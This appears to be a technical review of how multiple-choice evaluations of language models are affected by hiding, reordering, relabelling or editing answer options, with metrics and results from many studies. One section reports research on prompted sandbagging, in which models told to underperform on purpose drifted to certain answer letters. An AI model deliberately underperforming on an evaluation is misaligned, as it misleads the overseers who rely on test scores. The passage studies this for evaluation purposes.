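Some models score lower without options even when grading is more lenient. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), two judge models graded the free answers of two Qwen models and agreed closely with each other. On undamaged inputs, the Qwen models scored about 66% without options and about 90% with them. Lucky guesses can explain only part of this difference.

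The same benchmark illustrates how a list of options can clarify the task. On its most heavily corrupted inputs, where the right response was to decline to answer, accuracy was 57–72% with options and 8–22% without. The list included an option to abstain, which indicated that declining was acceptable. Models given only the question had to produce that response without this cue.

Many stems are also too open to have one right answer, even if they are grammatically complete. A filter that removes stems containing "which of the following" would keep "What is a desert environment like?", but "hot and sandy" is a sensible answer that matches none of the options. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in tests of theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe, want or feel. One item asks why a girl smiles at another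 girl while they watch children play. Without the options, the model speculated that the smile might signal agreement to go to the park. This guess was reasonable but didn't help in choosing between the options, which instead include amusement at a remembered joke and a suggestion to make new friends.

Options can also help a model use knowledge it has. A model that calculates 420 but sees only the options 4.2, 6.1, 7.5 and 9.3 has reason to check its work for a misplaced decimal point. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) posed 150 questions about the news to six chatbots, both with five options and without any. It attributes the gap between the two formats partly to elimination and partly to recognizing an answer being easier than recalling it. Recognition still requires knowledge, though less complete knowledge than recall does.

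Multiple-choice and open questions sometimes require different degrees of precision. One item in *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a benchmark of long recordings, asks when something happens. All five commercial models chose the correct timestamp from four options, but none could give the correct time without them. A rough idea of the time may have been enough to choose the right option, so the models could have understood the recording fairly well and still failed the open question.

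Whether to count such help against a model depends on how the score will be used. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis usually won't supply four candidates, so the free-text score is the better guide for this purpose, even if the model used the options legitimately. But E needs to be combined with other tests to show how the model reached its answer.

### When the options lower the score

Removing the options can also raise a model's score. Gong and colleagues removed them from HiToM, a benchmark of short stories in which people move objects between containers and leave the room. The questions ask where an object is, or where one person thinks another person thinks it is, with up to four layers of belief. Free answers are easy to grade because the answer is always a container named in the story. The example HiToM items in their paper have 15 options, and the last column below assumes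 that every item does.

| Model | With options | Without options | E for k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.549 | 0.691 | −0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0.481 | 0.629 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0.557 | 0.510 | 0.01 |

The two reasoning models improved by 14 and 15 points without the options, while Qwen3-8B with reasoning off fell by about 5. Gong and colleagues conclude that the options lead reasoning models to look for a justification for each candidate instead of following the story, and that non-reasoning models depend heavily on the options. In an example that supports the first claim, the reasoning trace jumps between candidates when the options are shown but works through the story in order when they are hidden.

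The second claim looks too strong. A model that knows 51% of the answers and guesses among 15 options on the rest would score about 54%, so guessing alone could account for about 3 of the 5 points.

The length of the traces also complicates the first claim. The team generally capped output at 2,048 tokens, or about 8,200 characters at a typical four characters per token. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so some of these responses may have been cut off before reaching an answer. When the team stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, accuracy rose to 0.706, a larger gain than from removing the options. The options may therefore have lowered accuracy by making the traces longer. That would still be an effect of the options, but it would not show that the model had replaced deduction with matching.

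Gong and colleagues built a two-stage method called Think-to-Match. The model first reasons without the options. When they appear, an inserted sentence prompts it to choose by intuition instead of reasoning again. The method improved accuracy on HiToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench, two theory-of-mind benchmarks with more open-ended questions. These results can't isolate the effect of hiding the options, because Think-to-Match also cuts the reasoning short after the model repeatedly uses the word "wait". On its own, that cutoff raised the accuracy of the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B on HiToM from 0.481 to 0.557.

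Seeing the options can help models on some items in a benchmark and hurt them on others. *LongAudioSpan* sorts pairs of an item and a model by whether the model succeeded in each format, setting aside the 39% of pairs with a partly correct free answer. In 19% of all pairs, the model succeeded only with the options, and in 6% only without them. Lucky guesses probably account for a good part of the 19%, but they can't explain the 6%. On one item about the gist of a recording, all five models answered correctly in their own words, but four chose a more dramatic distractor when they saw the options.

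*ClinEdge* (2026), a set of difficult medical cases graded by experts, shows an even more balanced mix of gains and losses. Seven models answered six cases with and without options, giving 42 pairs of verdicts. Ten verdicts changed from fail to pass when the options were removed, and six changed from pass to fail. On a case about the cervical spine, one model passed with options and all seven passed without them.

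*ClinEdge* treats the 38% of changed verdicts as proof of a format effect because the confidence interval excludes zero. But a share of changed verdicts can't be negative, and a model whose answers vary between runs would change some verdicts even if the format stayed the same. Repeated runs in each format are needed to separate this variation from a format effect. The averages alone would have hidden most of the changes, since the models passed 8 of the 42 with options and 12 without, a net difference of four, while sixteen verdicts changed.

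## Tests that reorder or relabel the options

Reordering the options changes the task much less than hiding part of an item does, because the stem and the wording of every option stay the same. If a model picks "arid and parched" in the desert item because of the option's content, it should pick that option again when it is moved to A or D. If the model outputs C by default, it will pick whichever option is at C.

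### Rotating, shuffling and relabelling

Cyclic rotation is the version of the test that takes the least compute. The evaluator repeatedly moves the first option to the end, so the contents ABCD become BCDA, then CDAB, then DABC. After four orders, each option has appeared once in each position. But most options keep their neighbours. If a model tends to choose the second of two similar, adjacent options, it will pick the same one in three of the four orders and look fairly stable.

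Full shuffling puts the options in random order, so it also changes which options are next to each other. Ten options have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so evaluators can only try a sample of them when the list is long.

Under both methods, the third option is still labelled C, so a preference for the letter C looks the same as a preference for third place. Relabelling separates the two by keeping the options in place and changing their letters, for example to B, D, A, C. A model that prefers the letter C will then choose the fourth option, while one that prefers third place will still choose the third, now labelled A.

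| Change to the item | What changes for each option | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic rotation | Letter and position | Most neighbours |
| Full shuffle | Letter, position and neighbours | Wording |
| Relabelling | Letter | Position and neighbours |
| Removing the labels | The letter disappears | Position and neighbours, but the model must answer in words |

### Flip rate, RStd and entropy

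The flip rate is the share of items on which the chosen content differs across orderings of the same options. If a model answers five items in four orders each and changes its chosen content at least once on two of them, its flip rate is 40%. An item counts the same whether the model deviates once or gives four different answers. Each extra order is another chance to deviate, so flip rates based on different numbers of orders aren't comparable.

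RStd measures whether a model does better when the correct answer stands at some positions than at others. Recall at a position is the share of items with the correct answer there that the model gets right. With K positions, recalls r₁ to r_K and their mean r̄,

RStd = √[(1/K) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²].

Recalls of 90, 70, 60 and 60 have a mean of 70. The squared deviations are 400, 0, 100 and 100, which average 150, so the standard deviation is 12.2.

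Normalized response-position entropy describes how evenly a model spreads its answers over the positions, and it requires no answer key. If pᵢ is the share of answers at position i,

H = −(1/ln K) Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

H is 1 when the answers are spread evenly and 0 when they all fall on one position. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give an H of 0.68.

The table shows what four invented models would score if an evaluator pooled all four rotations of a four-option test.

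| Model | Flip rate | RStd | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers C | 100% | 43.3 | 0 |
| Guesses evenly at random | About 98% | About 0 | About 1 |
| Always picks the longest option | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Knows every answer | 0% | 0 | 1 |

A random guesser flips almost as often as a model that always answers C, because four guesses agree on only one item in 64 on average. A high flip rate alone is therefore not evidence of a preference for a position. The last two rows are identical, so none of these measures distinguishes an expert from a model that exploits option length.

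### Early evidence on letters and positions

In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) used the answer key to find the orders that most helped and most hurt a model on each item. On logic puzzles with three options, GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 84.2% to 97.3%, and the older InstructGPT's ranged from 24.6% to 98.7%. Across all their tests, the gaps ran from about 13 to 75 points. An ordinary reordering of a benchmark would not move a score that far, because these tests chose the best or worst order for each item separately. With enough orders to choose from, even a model that guessed at random would show a gap of nearly 100 points.

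They conjectured that order matters when a model is unsure which of its top two or three options is right, and a preference for certain positions then decides its answer. As evidence, they reported that the gaps were larger where models made more errors, and that InstructGPT was also order-sensitive on more than 60% of the items on which GPT-4 was. One such question asks what most items in shops are even when they are on sale, and its options include both "overpriced" and "expensive". On over 94% of the sensitive items, the models' output also indicated that more than one option could be a highly probable answer. That figure is hard to interpret without the corresponding one for items on which order made no difference.

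Placing the top two options first and last generally strengthened the effect of order, and placing them side by side near the top of the list weakened it. A separate experiment in *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) kept the correct answer at D and swapped only the distractors at A and B. The swap still changed the models' answers significantly, and it affected GPT-3.5 Turbo more than GPT-4.

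Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, introduced RStd and tested whether letters or positions cause the bias. They first moved every correct answer on MMLU to the same position. Llama 30B scored 68.2% when the correct answers were all at A and 41.2% when they were all at D. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best at C (74.2%) and worst at D (60.9%).

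Llama's four accuracies give an RStd of 9.7. On 1,000 items with a balanced answer key, it answered A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, yet the entropy of its answers works out at 0.97. Entropy changes little even when a preference is strong enough to move accuracy by 27 points, so it is better suited to detecting extreme cases.

To separate the effect of letters from that of positions, Zheng and colleagues tested models with the labels shuffled but the options left in place, and again with the labels removed. GPT-3.5 Turbo's RStd on MMLU was 5.5 with ordinary labels, 5.1 with shuffled labels and 1.0 without labels. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the bias comes mainly from a preference for certain letters. The shuffled condition supports this well because the imbalance between letters persisted when they no longer marked fixed positions. Removing the labels gives weaker evidence because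 the model then had to write out the option it chose, and this change may explain some of the drop.

The result also varied by model. Without labels, Llama 30B and Falcon 40B were still markedly biased, and the RStd of Llama 2 13B and 70B rose slightly on MMLU and ARC. Their letter and position preferences may have partly cancelled each other out.

### Removing a letter preference with PriDe

If a model favours a letter, an evaluator can average its probabilities for each option over all the rotations, which costs as many runs per item as there are options. Zheng and colleagues proposed a cheaper correction called PriDe. It rests on the assumption that the probability of a letter is proportional to the product of two quantities:

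P(letter i) ∝ prior(letter i) × belief(content at i).

PriDe separates the probability a model gives each option letter into a prior, which is the model's preference for the letter itself, and a belief, which is its confidence in the option's content. It estimates the prior by rotating the options on a small sample of items, for example 5% of the test, and then divides the prior out of the letter probabilities on the remaining items. Neither step requires an answer key.

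A case with two options shows why this works. Suppose a model gives letter A odds of 4 to 1 when option X is at A and Y is at B, and odds of 1 to 1 when they are swapped. Each option appears at A once, so the effect of their content cancels in the geometric mean of the odds, leaving a preference of 2 to 1 for the letter A. Dividing the odds in each order by this preference gives odds of 2 to 1 in favour of X both times.

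PriDe assumes that a model's belief in an option doesn't depend on the option's position or on the options next to it. To the extent that it does, the correction fails, because no single prior captures the effect. PriDe also needs letter probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide, and it was designed for answers read from the first token. *Look at the Text* pointed out that this line of research had not established whether written answers are as sensitive to order.

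### Flips, imbalance and noise in newer models

In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Karl Hanna and Chen Feng tested written answers from GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 1,140 MMLU items, 20 from each subject, and the 1,172 items of ARC-Challenge. The models answered every item under each rotation of its options, either immediately with a letter or after brief step-by-step reasoning.

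Even at temperature 0, a model behind a commercial interface can give different answers to the same prompt. Hanna and Feng therefore ran 100 of the items on each benchmark four times with the options in the same order. They needed this baseline because a changed answer is an effect of order only if the model would not have changed it anyway. Both columns of percentages below use four answers per item, so they are directly comparable.

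| Model on MMLU | Flip rate over four rotations | Changed over four runs in the same order | RStd |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct | 20.3% | 0% | 2.02 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning | 13.1% | 4% | 0.61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, direct | 22.5% | 3% | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 21.2% | 12% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, direct | 31.2% | 1% | 2.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 33.8% | 21% | 3.59 |
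| Llama-3.1-8B, direct | 54.7% | 10% | 5.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 53.2% | 27% | 0.81 |

When the models answered directly, noise was small and most flips came from the order of the options. GPT-4.1 mini never changed its answer in the reruns but flipped on a fifth of the items when the options were rotated. On ARC-Challenge, where all four models were more accurate, flip rates for direct answers were lower, from 6.1% for GPT-4.1 mini to 30.0% for Llama. This fits the conjecture that order matters most when a model is unsure.

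Reasoning cut Llama's RStd from 5.56 to 0.81 but barely changed its flip rate. Llama changed its answers about as often as before, but the changes no longer favoured particular positions. Hanna and Feng take this as evidence that flip rate and RStd measure different things and that evaluators should report both.

When rerun with the options in the same order, Llama changed its answer on 27 of 100 items with reasoning and on 10 when it answered directly. Noise could therefore account for about half of its flips with reasoning but less than a fifth of those without. A hundred items are too few to subtract the noise exactly, but the flip rate probably stayed steady because reasoning made Llama less sensitive to order while random variation in the written reasoning added other flips.

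Hanna and Feng also tried the two-stage method, which initially hides the options. For GPT-4.1 mini on MMLU, this lowered the flip rate from 20.3% to 12.6% but left accuracy almost unchanged (81.8% and 81.6%). All four models they tested are small, and most of the items had four options, so the figures may not hold for larger models or longer lists of options.

### Where the flips arise

Hanna and Feng then varied two parts of the two-stage method: whether the model could see the options when it wrote its first answer, and whether a language model or a script matched that answer to an option. The script looked first for an option identical to the answer, then for one that contained the answer or was contained in it, and finally for the one closest in meaning. If no option was close enough, the script left the item unanswered, which counted as wrong. Each cell below gives accuracy on MMLU,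 then the flip rate, both in percent.

| Model | Options hidden, matched by a language model | Options hidden, matched by the script | Options visible, matched by a language model | Options visible, matched by the script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.6 / 12.6 | 46.7 / 0 | 84.2 / 16.8 | 83.4 / 16.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.1 / 16.5 | 44.7 / 0 | 83.0 / 20.6 | 86.2 / 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.5 / 31.8 | 40.7 / 0 | 73.2 / 31.8 | 59.2 / 29.4 |
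| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.4 / 49.4 | 37.4 / 0 | 63.1 / 53.8 | 59.0 / 51.6 |

When the options are hidden and the script chooses among them, the flip rate is necessarily zero, because the script compares the same answer with the same four texts whatever their order, but accuracy is below 47% for every model. The script left 14–20% of these items unanswered, and a free answer to "What is a desert environment like?" may share few words with "arid and parched". When the model could see the options, it tended to reuse their wording, and the script did much better.

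For the first column of results, the model wrote its first answer without the options, and Hanna and Feng reused that text for every rotation. Any flip must therefore have arisen when the model matched the text to an option. Llama still flipped on 49.4% of the items, and its RStd was 8.81, compared with 5.56 for direct answers. The RStd comparison is less secure because the two sets of answers came from separate deployments of Llama. These flips show that a model can settle on an answer from the stem and remain highly sensitive to order, so a flip doesn't show that the order affected its reasoning about the question.

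### Answers that largely ignore the content

A model known to choose by position is a useful check on these tests. Research on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, produced one by accident. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three small models to underperform on MMLU-Pro items with ten options. Models that recognized the correct answers and avoided them should have scored below the chance level of 10%, but none did. Llama-3-8B instead chose E or F for 58% of its answers, and the entropy of its answers fell from 0.977 to 0.793. However, the options had a fixed order, so the distractors at E and F might simply have been attractive.

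In the follow-up *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) rotated the options of 2,000 items, each by a random number of places from one to nine. Under the same instruction, Llama-3-8B chose E on 51.2% of the items in the original order and 49.9% after the rotation, although the rotation changed the content at E in every item. Entropy in the original order was 0.681, versus 0.972 when the model answered honestly.

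Accuracy depended heavily on the position of the correct answer. After the rotation, Llama's accuracy was 72.1% on items with the correct answer at E and 4.3% on items with the correct answer at A. Its accuracy was 38.0% when it answered honestly with the options in their original order, so the instruction to do badly raised its score on some items.

The results for single items are less clear. Before collecting the data, Cacioli registered a rule for confirming that Llama tracked position: it had to keep the same letter after the rotation on more than 50% of the items and meet two further conditions. Llama kept the same letter on 37.3%, followed the content to its new letter on 19.7% and did neither on 43.0%, which was an ambiguous outcome under the rule. When the test was repeated with random sampling at temperature 0.7, the item-level pattern nearly disappeared (18.1% same letter, 17.2%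 same content), although E and F remained the most frequent answers.

The 50% threshold was demanding, given how Llama spread its answers. If it had ignored the content and drawn letters at random from its observed shares, it would have repeated its letter on about 31% of the items and chosen the same content on about 8%. It actually chose the same content on 19.7%, so the content still had some influence. Accuracy at E suggests the same, because a model that ignored the content would have been right about 50% of the time when the correct answer was at E. It is fair to call this model "largely content-blind" under this instruction, but not completely so.

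The evidence is also narrow because it comes from a single-author preprint, and only one of the three models, which has 8 billion parameters, complied with the instruction. Rotating the options kept each letter in the same position, so the experiment can't show whether Llama preferred the letter E or the fifth position.

Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*. They altered Qwen3-8B by skipping or repeating some of its layers, the processing steps that a transformer normally runs in a fixed order. With layers 20 to 23 skipped, the model answered C on 76% of MMLU-Pro items. After the team shuffled the options, the model gave the same letter on 76.5% of items and chose the same content on 13.1%. The unaltered model gave the same letter on 25.3% and chose the same content on 48.9%.

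Shuffling the options also showed that most of the apparent improvements depended on the correct answer's position. The team had searched for a model alteration that turned a wrong answer into a right one and found one for 6,866 items. When rescored with the options in their original order, the altered models answered 94.2% of these items correctly. After a shuffle, they answered 17.7% correctly, not far above chance.

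### What a stable score or a stable answer leaves open

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to order sensitivity. When Westerhoff and colleagues shuffled the options for the unaltered Qwen3-8B, its accuracy only fell from 42.2% to 41.9%. But its answers changed from right to wrong on about 12% of all items and from wrong to right on about another 12%. These figures understate how often its answers changed, because they don't count switches from one wrong option to another.

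Cacioli also found that rotation did not significantly change the three small models' accuracy when they answered honestly, and suggests that they were stable because rotation keeps most options next to the same neighbours. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found much larger gaps, but they chose the best and worst order for each item, so gains and losses could not cancel. The two results may therefore differ mostly because the studies measured the effect of order differently.

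A model that chooses the same content in every order is not choosing by position alone. It must be responding to something in the options, but that could be a cue in their wording. For example, gemma-2b-it answered some WMDP-Bio items correctly in every order without seeing the question. A model that answers from the stem and finds a clear match will also make the same choice in every order, whether or not it compared the options. Order tests therefore need to be combined with tests that hide the question or the options, or that change what the options say.

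Options such as "All of the above" cause a separate problem, because they refer to the rest of the list. In Hanna and Feng's MMLU sample, such an option was correct on 41 items, 37 of them with the option at D. This affected accuracy at D even when the model scored each option alone, without letters or positions. GPT-4.1 mini was right on 77.4% of the items with the correct answer at D, and on 82.6% once Hanna and Feng excluded items where such an option was correct. At the other positions, its accuracy was 83.5% to 86.6%. Before the exclusion, the RStd was 3.20, which looked like position bias even though the model saw no positions.

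Pooling results over all rotations removes this distortion from RStd, because every item then counts once at every position. But rotation can invalidate items whose options refer to other options. "All of the above" has nothing above it at position A, and "Both A and B" may become false when other statements move to those letters. A model that changes its answer on such an item may be reading the options correctly. Leaving these items out of an order test is safer, as is keeping "All of the above" last and reordering only the options before it.

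## Tests that change what the options say

A model that chooses only by familiar wording can pass every test that changes the order of the options, so changing what the options say is a harder test. If a model evaluates the options, an evaluator can predict how each edit should affect its choice. The table lists four edits to the desert item, in which C, "arid and parched", is correct and A, "dry and covered in grass", is the nearest distractor.

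| Edit | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the correct option with a none-of-the-above option | C becomes "No other option is correct" | C |
| Remove every valid answer | Only A and B remain | Reject both, or give the right answer in its own words |
| Strengthen or add distractors | B becomes "arid, with dense undergrowth" | Still C |
| Paraphrase the correct option | C becomes "very dry, with little rain" | Still C |

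A model can meet all four expectations without comparing the options. It might infer "dry, with little rain" from the stem, look for a match, and choose the none-of-the-above option when it finds none. The edits are therefore better for testing whether a model's answer depends on what the options say than whether the model compares them.

### Replacing the correct option with "none of the above"

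Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, replaced one option with "None of the above" in MMLU items that they considered suitable for this edit. They tested 28 models, which reasoned step by step before answering. Average accuracy was 73.8% on the original items, 67.4% when the phrase replaced a random distractor, and 35.0% when it replaced the correct option. In the last case, six models scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

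Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" and didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. Some of their results on the English MMLU items were:

| Model | Original items | Edited items | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 17% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 27% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 29% | 28% |
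| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 86% |

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-70B and o3-mini, held up best. But the relative drop is a poor measure of robustness because it makes weak models look better than they are. Llama 2 7B appears more robust than GPT-4o only because its score started close to chance and could not fall much further. A model that guessed at random would show no drop. All of these models are from early 2025 or before, so current models may show drops of a different size.

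Tam and colleagues found much smaller losses in mathematics than in subjects that call for judgment. Their summary gives drops of 14.6% for mathematical reasoning and 48.1% for business ethics, while their analysis by subject gives 18% for college mathematics and 66.3% for business ethics. The figures disagree, but both sets show a larger drop in business ethics. The team's explanation is that a model solving a mathematics problem calculates the answer first and can then detect that no option matches it, whereas in business ethics it has to evaluate each option.

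When no option clearly matches, a model may choose the closest one. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes this as a general account of how models answer. Except for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the models tested consistently failed to choose "None of the above" on items from MMLU and the medical benchmark MedMCQA, even when the prompt included solved examples in which that option was correct. On the edited desert item, a model that picks the closest option would choose A, since "dry" is half right. Its answer would be wrong, but it would have used the content of the options to reach it. A wrong answer on an edited item is therefore not evidence that the model ignored the options.

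### When models choose the option

If "none of the above" is the correct answer on every edited item, a model that always chooses it gets a perfect score. Raman and colleagues prevented this by having it replace the correct answer in 1/k of cases, where k is the number of options, and a random distractor in the rest. Because they also shuffled the options, they worded it "No other option is correct" instead of "none of the above".

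Reasoning models scored 2 to 15 points lower in the two-stage setting than when they saw the ordinary options from the start. The loss looks modest because it is averaged over all the items, most of which still contained the correct answer. With four options, if the whole loss came from the quarter of items without the correct answer, accuracy on those items would have fallen by 8 to 60 points. The comparison also changes two things at once, since the models had to begin without the options and also deal with the new option.

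Raman and colleagues tried the same edit with the question hidden. Reasoning models then chose the none-of-the-above option 55.8% of the time, and non-reasoning models 30.1%, although it was correct only 25% of the time. In their written reasoning, reasoning models often took the missing question for a trick and considered "none of the above" a common answer to trick questions, which may explain why they chose it so often. Their lead over non-reasoning models shrank from 12.6 points to 5.3. The lead could have shrunk even if cues remained in the options, because a model that chooses "none of the above" on more than half of the items has fewer chances to use them.

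Accuracy alone can't distinguish a model that uses this option well from one that overuses it or avoids it. Suppose that the option is correct on 25 of 100 items. A model that never chooses it but gets everything else right scores 75%. Another model chooses it on all 25 of those items and also, wrongly, on 25 others, and it too scores 75%. Two further measures separate them:

- *Precision* is the share of the model's none-of-the-above answers that are correct. The second model's precision is 25/50, or 0.50. The first has none to calculate, because it never gives that answer.
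- *Recall* is the share of items with "none of the above" as the correct answer on which the model chooses it. It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

When the question was available, DeepSeek-R1 70B had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.58.

| Model | Chose the option when it was correct (recall) | Chose it when it was wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 58% | 6% | 0.85 |
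| Llama 3 70B | 46% | 10% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 48% | 43% | 0.38 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 36% | 37% | 0.21 |

DeepSeek-R1 70B rarely chose "none of the above" when the correct answer was listed, but when the correct answer was missing, it still chose a distractor 42% of the time. Raman and colleagues conclude that it, like most reasoning models, chooses "none of the above" selectively, when its reasoning leads to no other option. QwQ-32B is a clear exception. It chose "none of the above" about as often when that option was wrong as when it was right, so its choice didn't indicate whether the correct answer was missing.

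Precision also depends on how often the option is correct. DeepSeek's rates of 58% and 6% would give a precision of 0.76 if the option were correct in exactly one quarter of the items. The reported 0.85 implies a share of nearly 40%, so the scored items probably did not keep the planned one-quarter share. The two rates in the middle columns don't depend on this share, which makes them easier to compare across studies.

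### Aversion to the phrase, or a harder item

A drop after the edit may reflect avoidance of the phrase more than a failure to judge the options. Sánchez Salido and colleagues note that exams often include such an option but that it is seldom correct, so a model could learn to avoid it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% is consistent with this, since random guessing would score about 25%. Either the phrase itself or a plausible distractor must have steered the model away from the option.

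Tam and colleagues tested four wordings of the "None of the above" option on three models. Llama 8B's accuracy ranged from 13.4% with "Answer not found" to 32.3% with "None of the above". GPT-4o mini's ranged from 37.6% to 49.4% and was highest with a sentence stating that none of the options is correct. Accuracy varied with the wording, but no model exceeded 50% with any of the four.

Models never choosing the phrase can't be the whole explanation either. A model that never chose it would score higher when the phrase replaced a distractor, because only three options would remain. But the average score across the 28 models fell by 6 points.

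Training gives better evidence of reluctance. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of right and wrong responses to items that included "None of the above". Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% where that option was correct and fell from 64.1% to 54.7% where it was a distractor. Accuracy on ordinary items hardly changed (63.2% and 63.6%). The model had apparently learned little about the subjects but had become more likely to choose "None of the above". Much of its original drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from reluctance to choose that option, not from failing to recognize that the others were wrong.

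The edit can also make an item harder, or even invalid. One MMLU item asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The answer is "a fetus", but once that option is removed, the distractor "an embryo" is a sensible choice, because it is the stage just before. Tam and colleagues tried to exclude such items, but some probably remain, because GPT-4o did most of the screening and agreed with human labels on only 72.4% of a sample of 200. They also report a kappa of 0.82, which is inconsistent with that figure, since kappa never exceeds the raw agreement.

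Even a valid edit removes the chance to recognize the right answer, which makes items harder for people too. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 0.614 to 0.418 when "none of the above" was the correct answer. The models' average drop was about twice as large, but the comparison is rough because the tests and starting scores differ. A stricter test would use only items that a model answers correctly in its own words, and people would check that every remaining option is wrong.

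### Items with no valid answer

Leaving out the "none of the above" option avoids the problem with that phrase, but when every option is wrong, a model can then be right only by departing from the format. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025) gave models two wrong options and told them to "respond solely with A or B". They counted a response as a success if it pointed out that neither option was correct or gave the right answer even though it wasn't listed. Some prompts warned that the answer might not be listed, some gave no hint, and others told the model to pick an option regardless.

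They compared base models, trained only to continue text, with versions trained further to follow instructions or match human preferences. The results below are for simple addition problems. The "Control" column gives accuracy when one of the two options was correct.

| Model | Control | Warned | No hint | Told to pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B, base | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95.5% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, preference-trained | 89.1% | 53% | 16% | 16% |
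| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 100% | 49% | 40.9% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, post-trained | 94.5% | 1.8% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, base | 100% | 99% | 92% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, instruction-tuned | 86.4% | 30% | 12% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, preference-trained | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 99% | 0.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |

In both Qwen families, the base model did far better than its post-trained version. Góral and colleagues conclude that post-training can teach models to comply when they should object. The DeepSeekMath results complicate this conclusion, because instruction tuning nearly removed the ability to object but preference training completely restored it. So does the result on MMLU items, where the base version of Qwen2.5-14B did no better than its post-trained version.

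It is less certain that base models are better at evaluating the options. A base model that continues "What is 0 + 0?" with "0" earns the same credit as one that evaluates both options and rejects them. Some of the difference may therefore arise because base models are less likely to follow the instruction to answer with a letter.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results are the best evidence that instruction-following can hide a model's ability to detect errors. It rejected nearly all the pairs of wrong options after a warning and almost none without one. The addition problems were equally easy in both cases, so an inability to detect the error can't explain why it chose a letter when it had no warning. Changing the instruction also had a large effect on other models. Llama 3.1 405B succeeded on 42.5% of items with the original wording and averaged 80.2% over six similar wordings. Asking for step-by-step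 reasoning sharply raised the scores of the four models that Góral and colleagues tested this way.

Góral and colleagues replaced the numbers in the answer options with random nouns such as "chair" and "apple", and GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked one. Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2-Math-7B always objected. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku were no more likely to object to medical questions, where a wrong answer could do harm, than to addition questions.

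People also choose an option when none is valid, though less often than most of these models. Fifty volunteers each answered 27 ordinary questions and three with no valid answer. On average they noticed 2.02 of the three, and 14 volunteers noticed none.

Pressure to follow instructions explains less of the drop on none-of-the-above items, because a model can pick a letter as instructed and still be right.

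### More distractors and stronger ones

Adding distractors keeps the correct option in the list but gives the model more chances to be misled. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, Lee and Son (2026) asked models to find the one misspelled sentence in a list of 4 to 100 Korean sentences. They used 30 misspelled sentences and tested each one 1,000 times at every list length, with newly drawn distractors in random order. When the distractors were simple sentences, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy was still 99% with 100 options. The results below are for distractors of all difficulty levels.

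| Model | 4 options | 100 options | Expected from independent errors | Excess of answers among the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 98.8% | 85.7% | 67% | 2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 71.7% | 41% | 3 points |
| A.X-4.0 | 89.0% | 56.6% | 2% | 1 point |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 92.6% | 21.2% | 8% | 53 points |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 81.2% | 14.0% | 0.1% | 31 points |

Lee and Son interpret the drops as a sign that high scores with few options can rest on shortcuts. A simple calculation weakens this argument. Suppose that a model evaluates every option but wrongly prefers any given distractor to the correct answer with probability q. If these errors are independent, its accuracy with N options is

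a(N) = (1 − q)ᴺ⁻¹, so a(100) = a(4)³³.

The fourth column of the table gives the result. All five models did better, as they would if most errors came from a few difficult sentences. A model's score could therefore fall even from 93% to 21% without the model having used a shortcut when it had four options.

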